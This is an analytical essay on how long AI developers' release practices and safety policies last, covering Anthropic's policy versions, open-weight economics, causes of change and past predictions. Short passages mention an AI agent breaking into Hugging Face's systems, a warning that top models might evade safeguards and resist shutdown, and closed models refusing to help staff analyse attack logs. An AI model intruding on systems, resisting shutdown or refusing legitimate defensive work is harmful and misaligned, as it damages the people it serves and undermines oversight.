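The table includes these six spells because they are well known, and five are well known partly because they ended. A proper sample would list developers and record every practice of each one from its first model onward, including practices nobody wrote about. Without such a sample, the 95% range covers only chance variation among cases like these and leaves out the error from how they were chosen.

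The true uncertainty is also wider than 1.7 to 12 years because that range treats the spells as independent, and six connected spells contain less information than six unrelated ones. OpenAI's three spells make up almost two-thirds of the combined time. Two of them, its refusal to publish language-model weights and its hosted-only access, were largely the same decision counted twice for more than five years. Companies also respond to each other. The release of R1, which starts DeepSeek's spell, helped prompt the change of mind at OpenAI that ended another spell.

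### Four endings since August 2025

A more serious problem with the estimate is that the endings cluster. One came in November 2019 and the other four between August 2025 and December 2026, so the rates before and after the start of 2025 are very different.

| Period | Combined years | Endings | Endings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 13.2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2025 to 6 December 2026 | 6.8 | 4 | 0.59 |

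At the later rate, a practice would last 1.7 years on average. The calculation divides by the combined time that practices were in force, so the larger number of practices in the later period doesn't explain the difference.

The concentration of endings in the later period might be due to chance. That period contains 34% of the combined time, so if five endings fell at random across the whole record, four or more would land in it about 5% of the time. If DeepSeek's practice has not ended, there are only four endings, and three or more would land there 12% of the time. Even the 5% figure overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the dates. The record gives some reason to suspect that norms now end faster, but it can't establish that they do.

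A separate reason for suspicion is that AI itself has been improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

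If practices end after a certain amount of AI progress rather than a certain number of years, a norm that would have lasted four years at the old pace would last about two at the new one. That assumption fits safety policies tied to model capabilities better than it fits a company's choice of business model. METR's figure also covers only one developer.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's safety policy has the best-documented history of any framework, because the company dates and describes every change. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023.

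| Version | Date | Days since the previous version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Rewrite |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Edit |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Edit |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Edit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Edit |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Edit |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Edit |

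Anthropic's policy seems to have no version after 3.4. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that on 12 November the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was its August risk report. Version 3.4 had then been in force for 127 days, longer than the first three versions of the third policy combined.

Most of the changes across the policy's nine versions left its structure intact. The two rewrites came 392 and 497 days after the structures they replaced began. Half the intervals between versions are 43 days or shorter, so counting all versions alike would overstate how often the structure changes.

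Anthropic uses the word "rewrite" only for version 3.0, but version 2.0 also counts as one because it changed the term "safety level" from covering both models and safeguards to covering safeguards only. In version 2.0, Anthropic also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough below each threshold, and doubled the usual time between full assessments from three months to six. Version 2.0 kept the general promise to pause and version 3.0 dropped it, so restructuring a framework does not always end its commitments.

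Small edits can decide whether a safeguard applies, even when a policy keeps the same major version number. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.1 and again in 3.4. It first clarified that doubling the rate of progress meant progress in the models' overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

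Anthropic also changes its plans without issuing a new version of the policy, so the number of versions is only a minimum count of the changes. On 19 October it removed a completed goal from the separate roadmap that accompanies the policy. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

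Two rewrites in 3.2 years average one every 1.6 years, but the 95% range for that mean runs from about five months to 13 years. This range is too wide to be of much use, so one alternative is a method that needs no data on earlier endings.

### Gott's rule

In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method for estimating how much longer something will last from its present age alone. He had tried the idea when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built, giving even odds that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

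The rule assumes that we are looking at the thing at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of that life. Within that half, the time remaining ranges from three times the present age, if a quarter of the life has passed, to a third of the present age, if three-quarters has passed.

Version 3's structure, introduced with the February rewrite, is 285 days old on 6 December 2026. Gott's rule gives even odds that it will last for between a third of its current age and three times its current age, or 95 to 855 more days. That puts its end between 11 March 2027 and 9 April 2029, with a one-in-four chance that it ends sooner and a one-in-four chance that it lasts longer.

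The two earlier structures fit this range. After reaching 285 days old, the first lasted another 107 days and the second another 212. Both fall in the lower part of the range, and two cases are a very weak test.

Under Gott's rule, the chance that a practice lasts for a further period is its present age divided by the sum of that age and the period. For another year, this is 285 days divided by 650, or 44%. The constant rate from the six spells gives 78%. The methods disagree because, with a constant rate, age makes no difference to how long a practice has left, whereas under Gott's rule a practice that has lasted longer will probably go on for longer. Gott's rule therefore makes a young policy look fragile and OpenAI's long-standing hosted-only access look secure.

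The main objection to Gott's rule is that we usually know more than a thing's age. The rule would give an 80-year-old woman even odds of living to 160, because it leaves out what we know about human lifespans. For a safety policy, its 95% range runs from 7 days to 30 years, but 30 years is implausible given Anthropic's record of revising its policy.

Early December 2026 is also not a random moment for this policy. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research and, as Zinner reports, that it was still working out the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, summarising TechCrunch, had already reported that the company was considering an update to keep humans in control of developing frontier models. Anthropic then paused the general release of new frontier models. People are most likely to ask how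 long a policy will last when it is under this kind of strain, so the 50% range may put the policy's end too late.

But Anthropic can update its policy without rewriting it, as it did with four edits to the third version. A version 3.5 that strengthened its plans for this threshold would keep the same structure, while one that restored a general promise to pause would be hard to classify as either an edit or a rewrite.

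## Why do release norms change?

The age of a release practice is a poor guide to how long it will last if the reason for it is about to disappear. People usually explain changes in release practice in one of five ways: rivals or leaks make withholding a model pointless, the developer's commercial position changes, models become too dangerous, governments intervene, or new evidence about harm changes minds.

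A company's commercial position best explains most of the lasting changes since 2019 in who could download its strongest model. Rivals' releases explain much of the timing. Danger and government pressure became important only in 2026, and mainly for closed models. Evidence about harm has affected the pace of releases more than their final form.

### When someone else publishes first

A developer that withholds a model to prevent harm loses that reason once anyone can download an equally capable model. This explanation fits gpt-oss best, because OpenAI reconsidered its position soon after R1 appeared and later justified the release partly by what other open models could already do.

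Concern about misuse alone does not explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private after July 2022. By then, anyone could download BLOOM, which was as large as GPT-3, so OpenAI would have had little reason to keep withholding the weights if its only aim was to prevent misuse.

### What a delay is worth

The marginal-risk argument is a comparison between the harm prevented by withholding a model and the loss to honest users who can't use it. Withholding prevents harm only until an equivalent open model appears, so its benefit is roughly the extra harm that release would cause each month multiplied by the open-weight lag in months. The loss to honest users also grows with each month the model is withheld.

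Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model would let criminals do $10 million of extra damage a month and would be worth $6 million a month to businesses and researchers.

| | Four-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented by withholding | $40 million | $120 million |
| Value lost to honest users | $24 million | $72 million |
| Net benefit of withholding | $16 million | $48 million |

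A shorter lag makes withholding less valuable, but it doesn't by itself make publishing the better choice, because the benefit and the cost shrink together. It can do so if withholding also has a fixed cost. If guarding the weights and checking users cost another $30 million regardless of the lag, withholding would lose $14 million with a four-month lag and gain $18 million with a twelve-month one. Most recent estimates of the general lag are closer to four months.

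One reply is that defenders can use the delay to make repairs. The table assumes that the damage would continue at the same rate, but suppose defenders can stop it completely after six months of work with the model. If the developer publishes at once, criminals do $60 million of damage during the repairs. If it withholds the model from everyone, they do the same damage later, because defenders get no head start. If it gives defenders early access, a four-month lag reduces the damage to $20 million, because criminals have only two months before the repairs are finished, and a twelve-month lag prevents it entirely. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software.

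In practice, nobody knows exactly how long repairs or copying will take. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before capable attackers get a substitute and before the developer publishes the model:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the number of years until publication.

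1. If repairs take six months on average, μ is 2.
2. If attackers need four months on average, λ is 3. If they need twelve, λ is 1.
3. If the developer plans to publish after one year, defenders finish in time with a probability of 40% in the four-month case and 63% in the twelve-month case.

Even the longer lag fails more than a third of the time, because in the formula some attackers succeed much sooner than average and some repairs take much longer. A delay as long as a year works only 11% of the time if repairs take two years on average and attackers need three months.

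Another reply is that each release shortens the lag for other models. DeepSeek's publication of R1 gave many people a faster way to get a reasoning model, which reduced what any American company could gain by withholding one. Each release raises the baseline for the next, as the stages of GPT-2's release did. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous. The least cautious developer able to build such a model can therefore shorten the lag for everyone.

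Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, since people may later retrain the model and weaken its protections. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should lead to a new evaluation.

Withholding also delays some people more than others. A spy agency may steal the weights or train its own model on the closed model's output, while a small security team may have no alternative. Restrictions meant for attackers can therefore hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its systems. Closed models refused to help analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands, so the company's staff ran the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Publishing more weights would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which OpenAI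 traced mainly to one of its own internal research models.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed came out best in 32%. Developers can therefore use the marginal-risk argument to identify what needs measuring, but they can't use it to choose a release policy until someone has measured it.

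### Why followers open and leaders close

A company with the best model can charge for access, and publishing the weights would let others sell the same model for less. A company further behind has less revenue to lose, and free weights can attract users who would not have paid for a second-best service.

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tested part of this account on 86 models. He measured how far each model's MMLU score exceeded that of the best open model at the time. Each additional 10 MMLU points of lead was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer opened the model. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than other organisations. Among for-profit developers, however, Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than the others.

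The MMLU score made almost no difference once Habibi accounted for the lead. This is only weak evidence against the idea that developers close models when they cross a danger threshold, because MMLU does not measure dangerous abilities and the models date from before 2025.

The result for a model's lead over open alternatives is consistent with both commercial motives and concern about marginal risk, since a model far ahead could earn more money and also cause more additional harm. The differences between kinds of company are better evidence of commercial motives, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has other products to sell.

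Releasing a model openly can be profitable for a company with other products. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is a leading model, with Meta, which can use one to support its other businesses. Outsiders' work on an open model can also improve Meta's own products. Habibi compared language-model researchers with programmers outside AI and found that the researchers contributed 40% to 140% more on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after Meta introduced LLaMA. But so much else was happening in AI in early 2023 that LLaMA may not have caused all of the increase.

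Several Chinese startups have opened their models, although a developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) thought startups were unlikely to do so because access to the model was their main product. Zhipu (Z.ai) kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. One of its product directors, quoted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), said that the company could still earn money from its API, and that it had to publish weights to enter the American market because Americans would not trust a Chinese company's API.

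Openness also helps Chinese developers that are short of chips, as Moonshot was. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption.

DeepSeek shows that a company can give its weights away and still sell access. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's own February 2025 analysis, which put income from R1's API at about $562,000 a day. Many customers would rather pay DeepSeek than run such a large model themselves.

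Muse Spark fits the commercial account best. Meta published its strongest models while it sold no access to them, then kept Muse Spark closed when it began offering an API to partners. Alibaba's changes also fit. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about API revenue. Webster thinks business reasons most likely explain why Alibaba later kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model behind its API. When Alibaba resumed publishing with Qwen 3.8, it asked outside companies hosting the model for a share of their revenue.

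But a company may still release its weights when its model is better than other open models. DeepSeek and Moonshot each published the strongest open model of the day, probably because they were still behind the companies with the leading closed models and competed with them for customers.

Growing competition can also make a company either more or less open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models an established developer that becomes less open when it faces a new competitor, to keep customers from taking what they have learned to the competitor's model. Under the marginal-risk argument, the same competitor would make publishing safer. In 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, then published it after Kimi K3 appeared.

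The commercial account does not explain the restricted release of Mythos Preview. A company with the best model should want to sell access to as many people as it can serve, but Anthropic offered this one only to selected organisations.

### How bond markets reacted

If openness changes who profits from AI, investors might react differently to open and closed releases. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) looked for such a difference in US government bond yields, the returns investors receive for lending to the government. He studied 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. His method accounted for the general trend and for overlapping releases.

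Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open models. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the rise around open releases was harder to distinguish from the trend. When Björkegren combined all the releases, he found no clear effect. Neither the models' performance nor their distance from the frontier explained the pattern, and among open models it did not matter whether the developer was Chinese.

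One possible reason is that open models lead many more companies to borrow and invest in AI. Investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger, or other news may have coincided with the releases. The study gives some support to the idea that openness matters economically, but almost none to any particular explanation of why developers choose it, because bond yields don't measure developers' profits and the results for technology shares were too uncertain.

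### Who signed the July 2026 open letter

Commercial interests were easier to see in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories argued that such models increase competition, let customers control their own data, and let more people find and fix weaknesses. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release, but thought defenders needed models as capable as those attackers used. They also asked the government not to treat distillation in general as theft.

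The first signatories of the open-weights letter, who included chipmakers, server sellers, software companies and investors, had good commercial reasons to want open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) explains that many companies running open models, unlike the largest cloud providers, do not design their own chips and so are natural customers for Nvidia.

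According to the same article, none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Meta was a partial exception because its Muse Spark model was still closed.

OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. This weakens the simplest commercial explanation, but signing required little of them. The letter did not commit anyone to publish a model, and both companies could keep publishing weaker models while selling access to their best ones. By August, the letter had more than 200 signatories, including Amazon.

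Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Critics said it was protecting its business, and it had a lot to protect. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and the White House had accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3.

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* accused the company of inconsistency. In June, Anthropic had objected to the order against Fable 5, arguing that other public models had the same abilities. That argument resembles the case for open weights. But the article accepts that there is a coherent distinction between selling access to a model one controls and publishing a file that anyone can alter.

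### Amodei's reasons for not signing

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and described those without dangerous abilities as a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses, and give customers more control.

He disagreed with their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

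Amodei also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, since the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights. He proposed three measures:

- stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
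- act against large-scale distillation of American models
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

His opposition to a ban is evidence against the charge of pure self-interest, because a ban would have helped Anthropic. But the first two measures would also weaken its Chinese competitors, so Anthropic's interests still largely match its stated concerns. The third would apply to Anthropic too, but would burden open models more if regulators tested them without the filters that protect a hosted service.

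Neither Amodei nor the signatories showed whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the answer probably differs by field. Software companies can often send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

### Danger thresholds

A developer may change its practice because a new model can do something earlier models could not. Mythos Preview is the clearest case, since Anthropic gave up potential sales by limiting the launch and named the ability that worried it. A limited launch can also attract publicity and save computing power, but those benefits do not explain why Anthropic later blocked hacking requests on a model it sold to everyone.

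Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though it could sometimes carry out a whole network attack unaided. If companies decided what to publish based on ability alone, there would have been more reason to withhold K3 than GPT-2, so danger thresholds do not explain K3's release.

DeepSeek's December policy is harder to explain. It concerns dangerous abilities, but DeepSeek measures most of them against rivals' models. The company's founder had also shown little public concern about them. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in his four-hour meeting with investors. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he told them openness and making money were compatible.

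### Government pressure

Governments can change release practice by order, by request, or by leading companies to expect new rules. Only an order explains why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for all users three days after launch. But no government is known to have asked OpenAI to keep GPT-3 closed in 2020, or Meta to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026.

The prospect of new rules in China may have influenced DeepSeek. In May 2026, a legal scholar at a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court proposed three tiers of control. Developers would register basic open models with the authorities, frontier models would need a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would generally stay closed. Cheung and Wang report that by July the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In September, a Chinese standards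 committee warned that the strongest models might evade safeguards and resist shutdown.

Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in attitude. The dates fit, but there is no public evidence that officials asked for the policy, and DeepSeek was not among the companies named at the ministry's meetings. Webster suggests that Chinese officials can wait, because American developers will probably encounter new dangers first.

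### Evidence about harm

Studies and incidents can also lead developers to change their minds about how dangerous a release is. GPT-2's staged release is the best example, though rivals had released larger models by the time OpenAI published the full version.

The same evidence does not explain why OpenAI then released GPT-3 more restrictively. Evidence of harm has not reliably led developers to restrict releases either. Companies such as Black Forest Labs still publish the weights of image generators, even though Stable Diffusion 1.5 proved able to produce abuse material.

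Evidence of harm tends to come late, because some harms appear only after many people have used a model. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open models are safe. A developer that waits for clear proof of harm may get that proof only after publishing the weights.

### Stated and likely causes

The evidence for what caused a change is strongest when a developer acted under a known order or against its commercial interest. It is weakest when several possible causes changed at about the same time, as they did before Meta published Muse Spark and before DeepSeek adopted its policy.

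| Change | Stated cause | Likely main cause | Where the two differ | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes all of GPT-2, 2019 | Little sign of misuse | Little sign of misuse, and rivals' models | Rivals probably mattered more than OpenAI said | Moderate |
| OpenAI offers GPT-3 only through an API, 2020 | Revenue, easier access and control of misuse | Commercial position | Safety probably mattered less than revenue | Moderate |
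| Meta publishes its Llama models, 2023–24 | Benefits to Meta, its users and safety | Commercial position | Safety was probably secondary | Moderate |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, 2025 | A rethink of open source, and little added risk | Rivals' open models | Competition probably mattered more than OpenAI said | Moderate |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Pausing alone would not help if rivals continued | Rivals, and perhaps commercial pressure | Anthropic put less weight on its own commercial interest | Moderate |
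| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Safety and competition | Commercial position | Safety was probably secondary | Moderate |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Dangerous hacking ability | Dangerous hacking ability | No clear difference | Strong |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5, June 2026 | Government order | Government order | No difference | Strong |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark, October 2026 | An earlier promise to open its models | Rivals' open models | The promise does not explain the timing | Weak |
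| DeepSeek sets conditions for publishing, December 2026 | Danger | Danger, and perhaps expected regulation | DeepSeek may have acted before the government did | Weak |

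## What does the record let us predict about future deployment?

Anyone who writes a plan for AI safety has to decide which parts of today's arrangements to treat as fixed. The history since 2019 suggests an argument for treating very few of them that way:

1. Developers have often reversed their release practices within a few years.
2. The causes of those reversals still operate.
3. Nothing holds present practice in place more firmly than it held past practice.
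4. Plans should therefore not assume that present arrangements will last.

The argument is a good reason not to rely on any one company's policy. It is much weaker when applied to the oldest practice still in force, and its third premise no longer holds in every case.

### Six years of hosted access

OpenAI has offered its strongest model only as a hosted service since June 2020. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, and Google publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but not those of Gemini. These companies have changed their prices, waitlists and safeguards many times without letting anyone download their best models. The first premise describes open releases and safety promises much better than the practice of keeping the best models' weights private.

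Closed practice probably lasts longer than open practice because a company loses more by ending it. A company that publishes its best model gives away what it was selling and cannot take it back, while an open developer can stop publishing without announcing a decision, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth.

The first premise also depends on a handful of linked cases. Many Chinese labs initially built their models on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Meta's decision to publish Llama therefore helped start an industry whose models later put pressure on OpenAI to release gpt-oss. This means Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI are not fully independent tests of how long a practice lasts.

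This makes the average lifetime less certain and doesn't make planning any easier. If a plan fails only when three arrangements all end in the same year, and each has the 22% yearly chance of ending that the six measured spells suggest, the plan has about a 1% chance of failing in a given year if the endings are independent, and a 22% chance if one ending always sets off the others. The true chance is somewhere between, so arrangements that seem to back each other up give less protection than a planner might think.

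### The crackdown that did not come

The second premise has a different weakness. A cause can operate for a long time without producing the expected effect. Since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, observers have speculated that the Chinese government would force its companies to close their models. It had not done so by August 2026, and Webster reviewed the reasons people had given for expecting it.

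Webster doubts that dissidents would use open models against the Communist Party, because reaching many people online in China requires passing several identity checks, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. He considers cyberattacks on China more plausible, but notes that an attacker would also need skill and computing power. A laboratory demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might alarm China's leaders more. Even then, they could require developers to filter the training data instead of banning publication.

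Webster compares the question to the one American political scientists kept asking about why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. One of his professors had likened this to waiting for Godot. The comparison is a useful warning against concluding that a practice must be about to end because there are many pressures on it.

The pressures on DeepSeek had an effect in December through the company's own policy, not through a known government order. These pressures can conflict, since a rival's open model makes it less risky to publish a similar one, while a jump in hacking ability makes it riskier to publish the next. The second premise therefore supports the prediction that practice will keep changing, but not that it will become steadily more closed.

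### What the laws hold in place

The third premise was reasonable in 2023, when developers' safety commitments were almost entirely voluntary. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bind large developers. In its 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI supports the two American laws and Illinois's SB 315. It describes their common features as transparency, public reporting on catastrophic-risk tests and safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and enforceable accountability. It also wants Congress to pass a federal framework. Duties that a leading company publicly supports are less likely to disappear altogether, although a federal law could replace them with weaker ones.

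These laws mostly protect the public's right to know what a developer does about severe risks. They leave developers to decide who may use a model and whether to publish its weights, so the third premise still roughly holds for access.

The voluntary frameworks can also change. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, took this as a sign that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's rewrite of its own framework ten months later makes his reading look fair, at least for promises that depend on what rivals do.

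For a few years, planners can reasonably assume that large developers will have to disclose how they manage risk and that the leading closed developers will keep the weights of their best models private. They should not count on any particular company keeping its current policy.

### What Bostrom and OpenAI expected

Since before GPT-2, people have been predicting how openly developers would share AI, and how accurate they have been gives some idea of what anyone can predict now.

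In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focused mainly on sharing code and research, because few people then thought of weights as a separate question. He pointed out that a project could start open, collect the benefits, and close when AI became dangerous. But he also argued that if a project can reverse its openness, that openness is not a credible commitment to share advanced AI with everyone.

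This anticipated Meta's case well. Many developers treated Zuckerberg's 2024 letter as a commitment, but Meta kept its next flagship model closed. Bostrom also thought that a culture of sharing, or promises that developers could not easily abandon, might lock in openness. So far, no single company has been locked in this way. He noted that OpenAI had made openness part of its brand, but less than two years later OpenAI declined to publish GPT-2 in full.

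Bostrom was also right about one consequence of openness. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, the race becomes so close that a leader can't pause without giving up its lead. In February 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. In November it decided to delay training and some releases, so a leader can still pause briefly. We don't yet know whether one could pause for six months, the example Bostrom used, without losing its lead.

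In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It withheld GPT-2 about ten months later. The prediction was correct and unusually candid, but OpenAI controlled the outcome. The reason it gave was also incomplete, since it cited competition as well as safety when it withheld the technical details of GPT-4. The Charter also predicted that sharing safety research would become more important, which fits OpenAI's decision to publish its tests of a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

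OpenAI's August 2019 prediction that staged release would become a foundation of responsible publication did worse. OpenAI had some evidence for it, because others were copying the approach. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for instance, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, to match the versions of GPT-2 and GROVER that were then public. Yet the most important open models since, including Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss, came out with all their weights on the first day. Staged access with selected partners did return in 2026, but for closed models, so OpenAI had identified a useful method but misjudged where developers would use it.

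### What Zuckerberg and the State of AI Report expected

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but they did not. He also expected open models to become the standard, as Linux had, but gave no date. The evidence on that is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls open-weight models more competitive than ever, but closed models still lead, and most of the strongest open ones come from Chinese companies rather than Meta.

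The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Three of these predictions directly concern release practice.

The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. It later counted the prediction as correct, citing GPT-2 and a decision by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, not to disclose its research by default. Both organizations did withhold work, but OpenAI's main stated concerns were spam, impersonation and fake news, not rivalry between countries.

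One 2024 forecast was that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek's R1 did so within months, though narrowly and not on every test.

The third prediction, from 2025, was that a major AI lab would return to publishing frontier models to win over the Trump administration. To count the prediction as correct, State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* required a major frontier lab to release, or promise to release, a model at or near the frontier and explicitly justify this by American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national strategy. gpt-oss did not count because it came out before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier.

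A year later, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this prediction a hit too. It cites models from the startup Poolside and the chipmaker Nvidia, a promise from the startup Reflection, and major labs' support for open-weight advocacy. None of this clearly meets the original test. Poolside and Reflection are not major frontier labs, and signing a letter does not count as releasing a model. A partial hit would be fairer, especially since the explanation gives no evidence that anyone published a model to please the administration.

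| Prediction | Direction | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2017: an open project may later close | Right | No date | Partly right |
| OpenAI, 2018: it will publish less | Right | No date | Incomplete |
| State of AI Report, 2018: a major institution stops publishing key work | Right | Right | Wrong |
| OpenAI, 2019: staged release becomes a foundation | Wrong for weights, partly right for hosted access | No date | Partly right |
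| Zuckerberg, 2024: open models become the standard, and Llama leads | Partly right | Wrong for Llama | Partly right |
| State of AI Report, 2024: an open model surpasses o1 | Right | Right | None given |
| State of AI Report, 2025: a major lab reopens for political reasons | Partly right | Right for what happened | Unproven |

### Was direction easier to foresee than timing?

State of AI Report (2026) identifies wrong timing, more than wrong direction, as the main thing its missed predictions have in common. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

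This comparison unfairly favors predictions of direction, though. Three of the seven predictions in the table have no date, so they can't be late. Someone who predicts a trend can also keep saying the prediction was early if the trend doesn't appear. Of the four predictions with dates, only Zuckerberg's clearly missed.

Release practice has also moved both toward and away from openness since 2019, so predictions of more openness and predictions of less would each have been right for part of the time. The successful predictions were mostly about how release decisions work. Bostrom saw that a company can abandon openness, and OpenAI saw that stronger models would make publishing harder to justify. Both could be confident of this without knowing when practice would change.

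Predicting who would act was harder. The State of AI Report describes some of its own misses as picking the right trend but the wrong actor. People who expected Beijing to restrict open models made the same mistake, since DeepSeek wrote its own conditions.

Their overall record suggests keeping expectations modest. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% came fully true. Downgrading the 2025 prediction about open models would lower this only to 46%. In a July 2026 analysis, with half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on company behaviour and products but 38% on geopolitics. Release practice may therefore be harder for them to predict now that governments have a larger part in it, but the geopolitics score rests on only four predictions, and one more hit in place of a miss would have raised it to 63%.

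### Planning as if it happened now

If nobody can say when arrangements will change, one response is to plan for a world like the present one. In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a version of this that he called nearcasting. He suggested asking what people should do about transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, if it arrived in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's.

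He argued that a concrete setting lets people discuss particular actions and then ask how the real future might differ. He also thought that planning for a world where such AI arrives soon is especially valuable, because that world leaves the least time to react. If people repeat the exercise every so often, they can see how their advice changes and learn from it. His main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures.

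A planner writing a nearcast in August 2022 could have assumed that companies would offer their strongest models through hosted services, and that would still be right. But the plan would have left out most of the institutions that now matter. LLaMA came out six months later, Anthropic published its first safety policy more than a year later, and no state yet had a law like California's SB 53.

Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within about a year. Magma can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying something similar and less safe, either because it has a large lead or because its competitors are equally careful.

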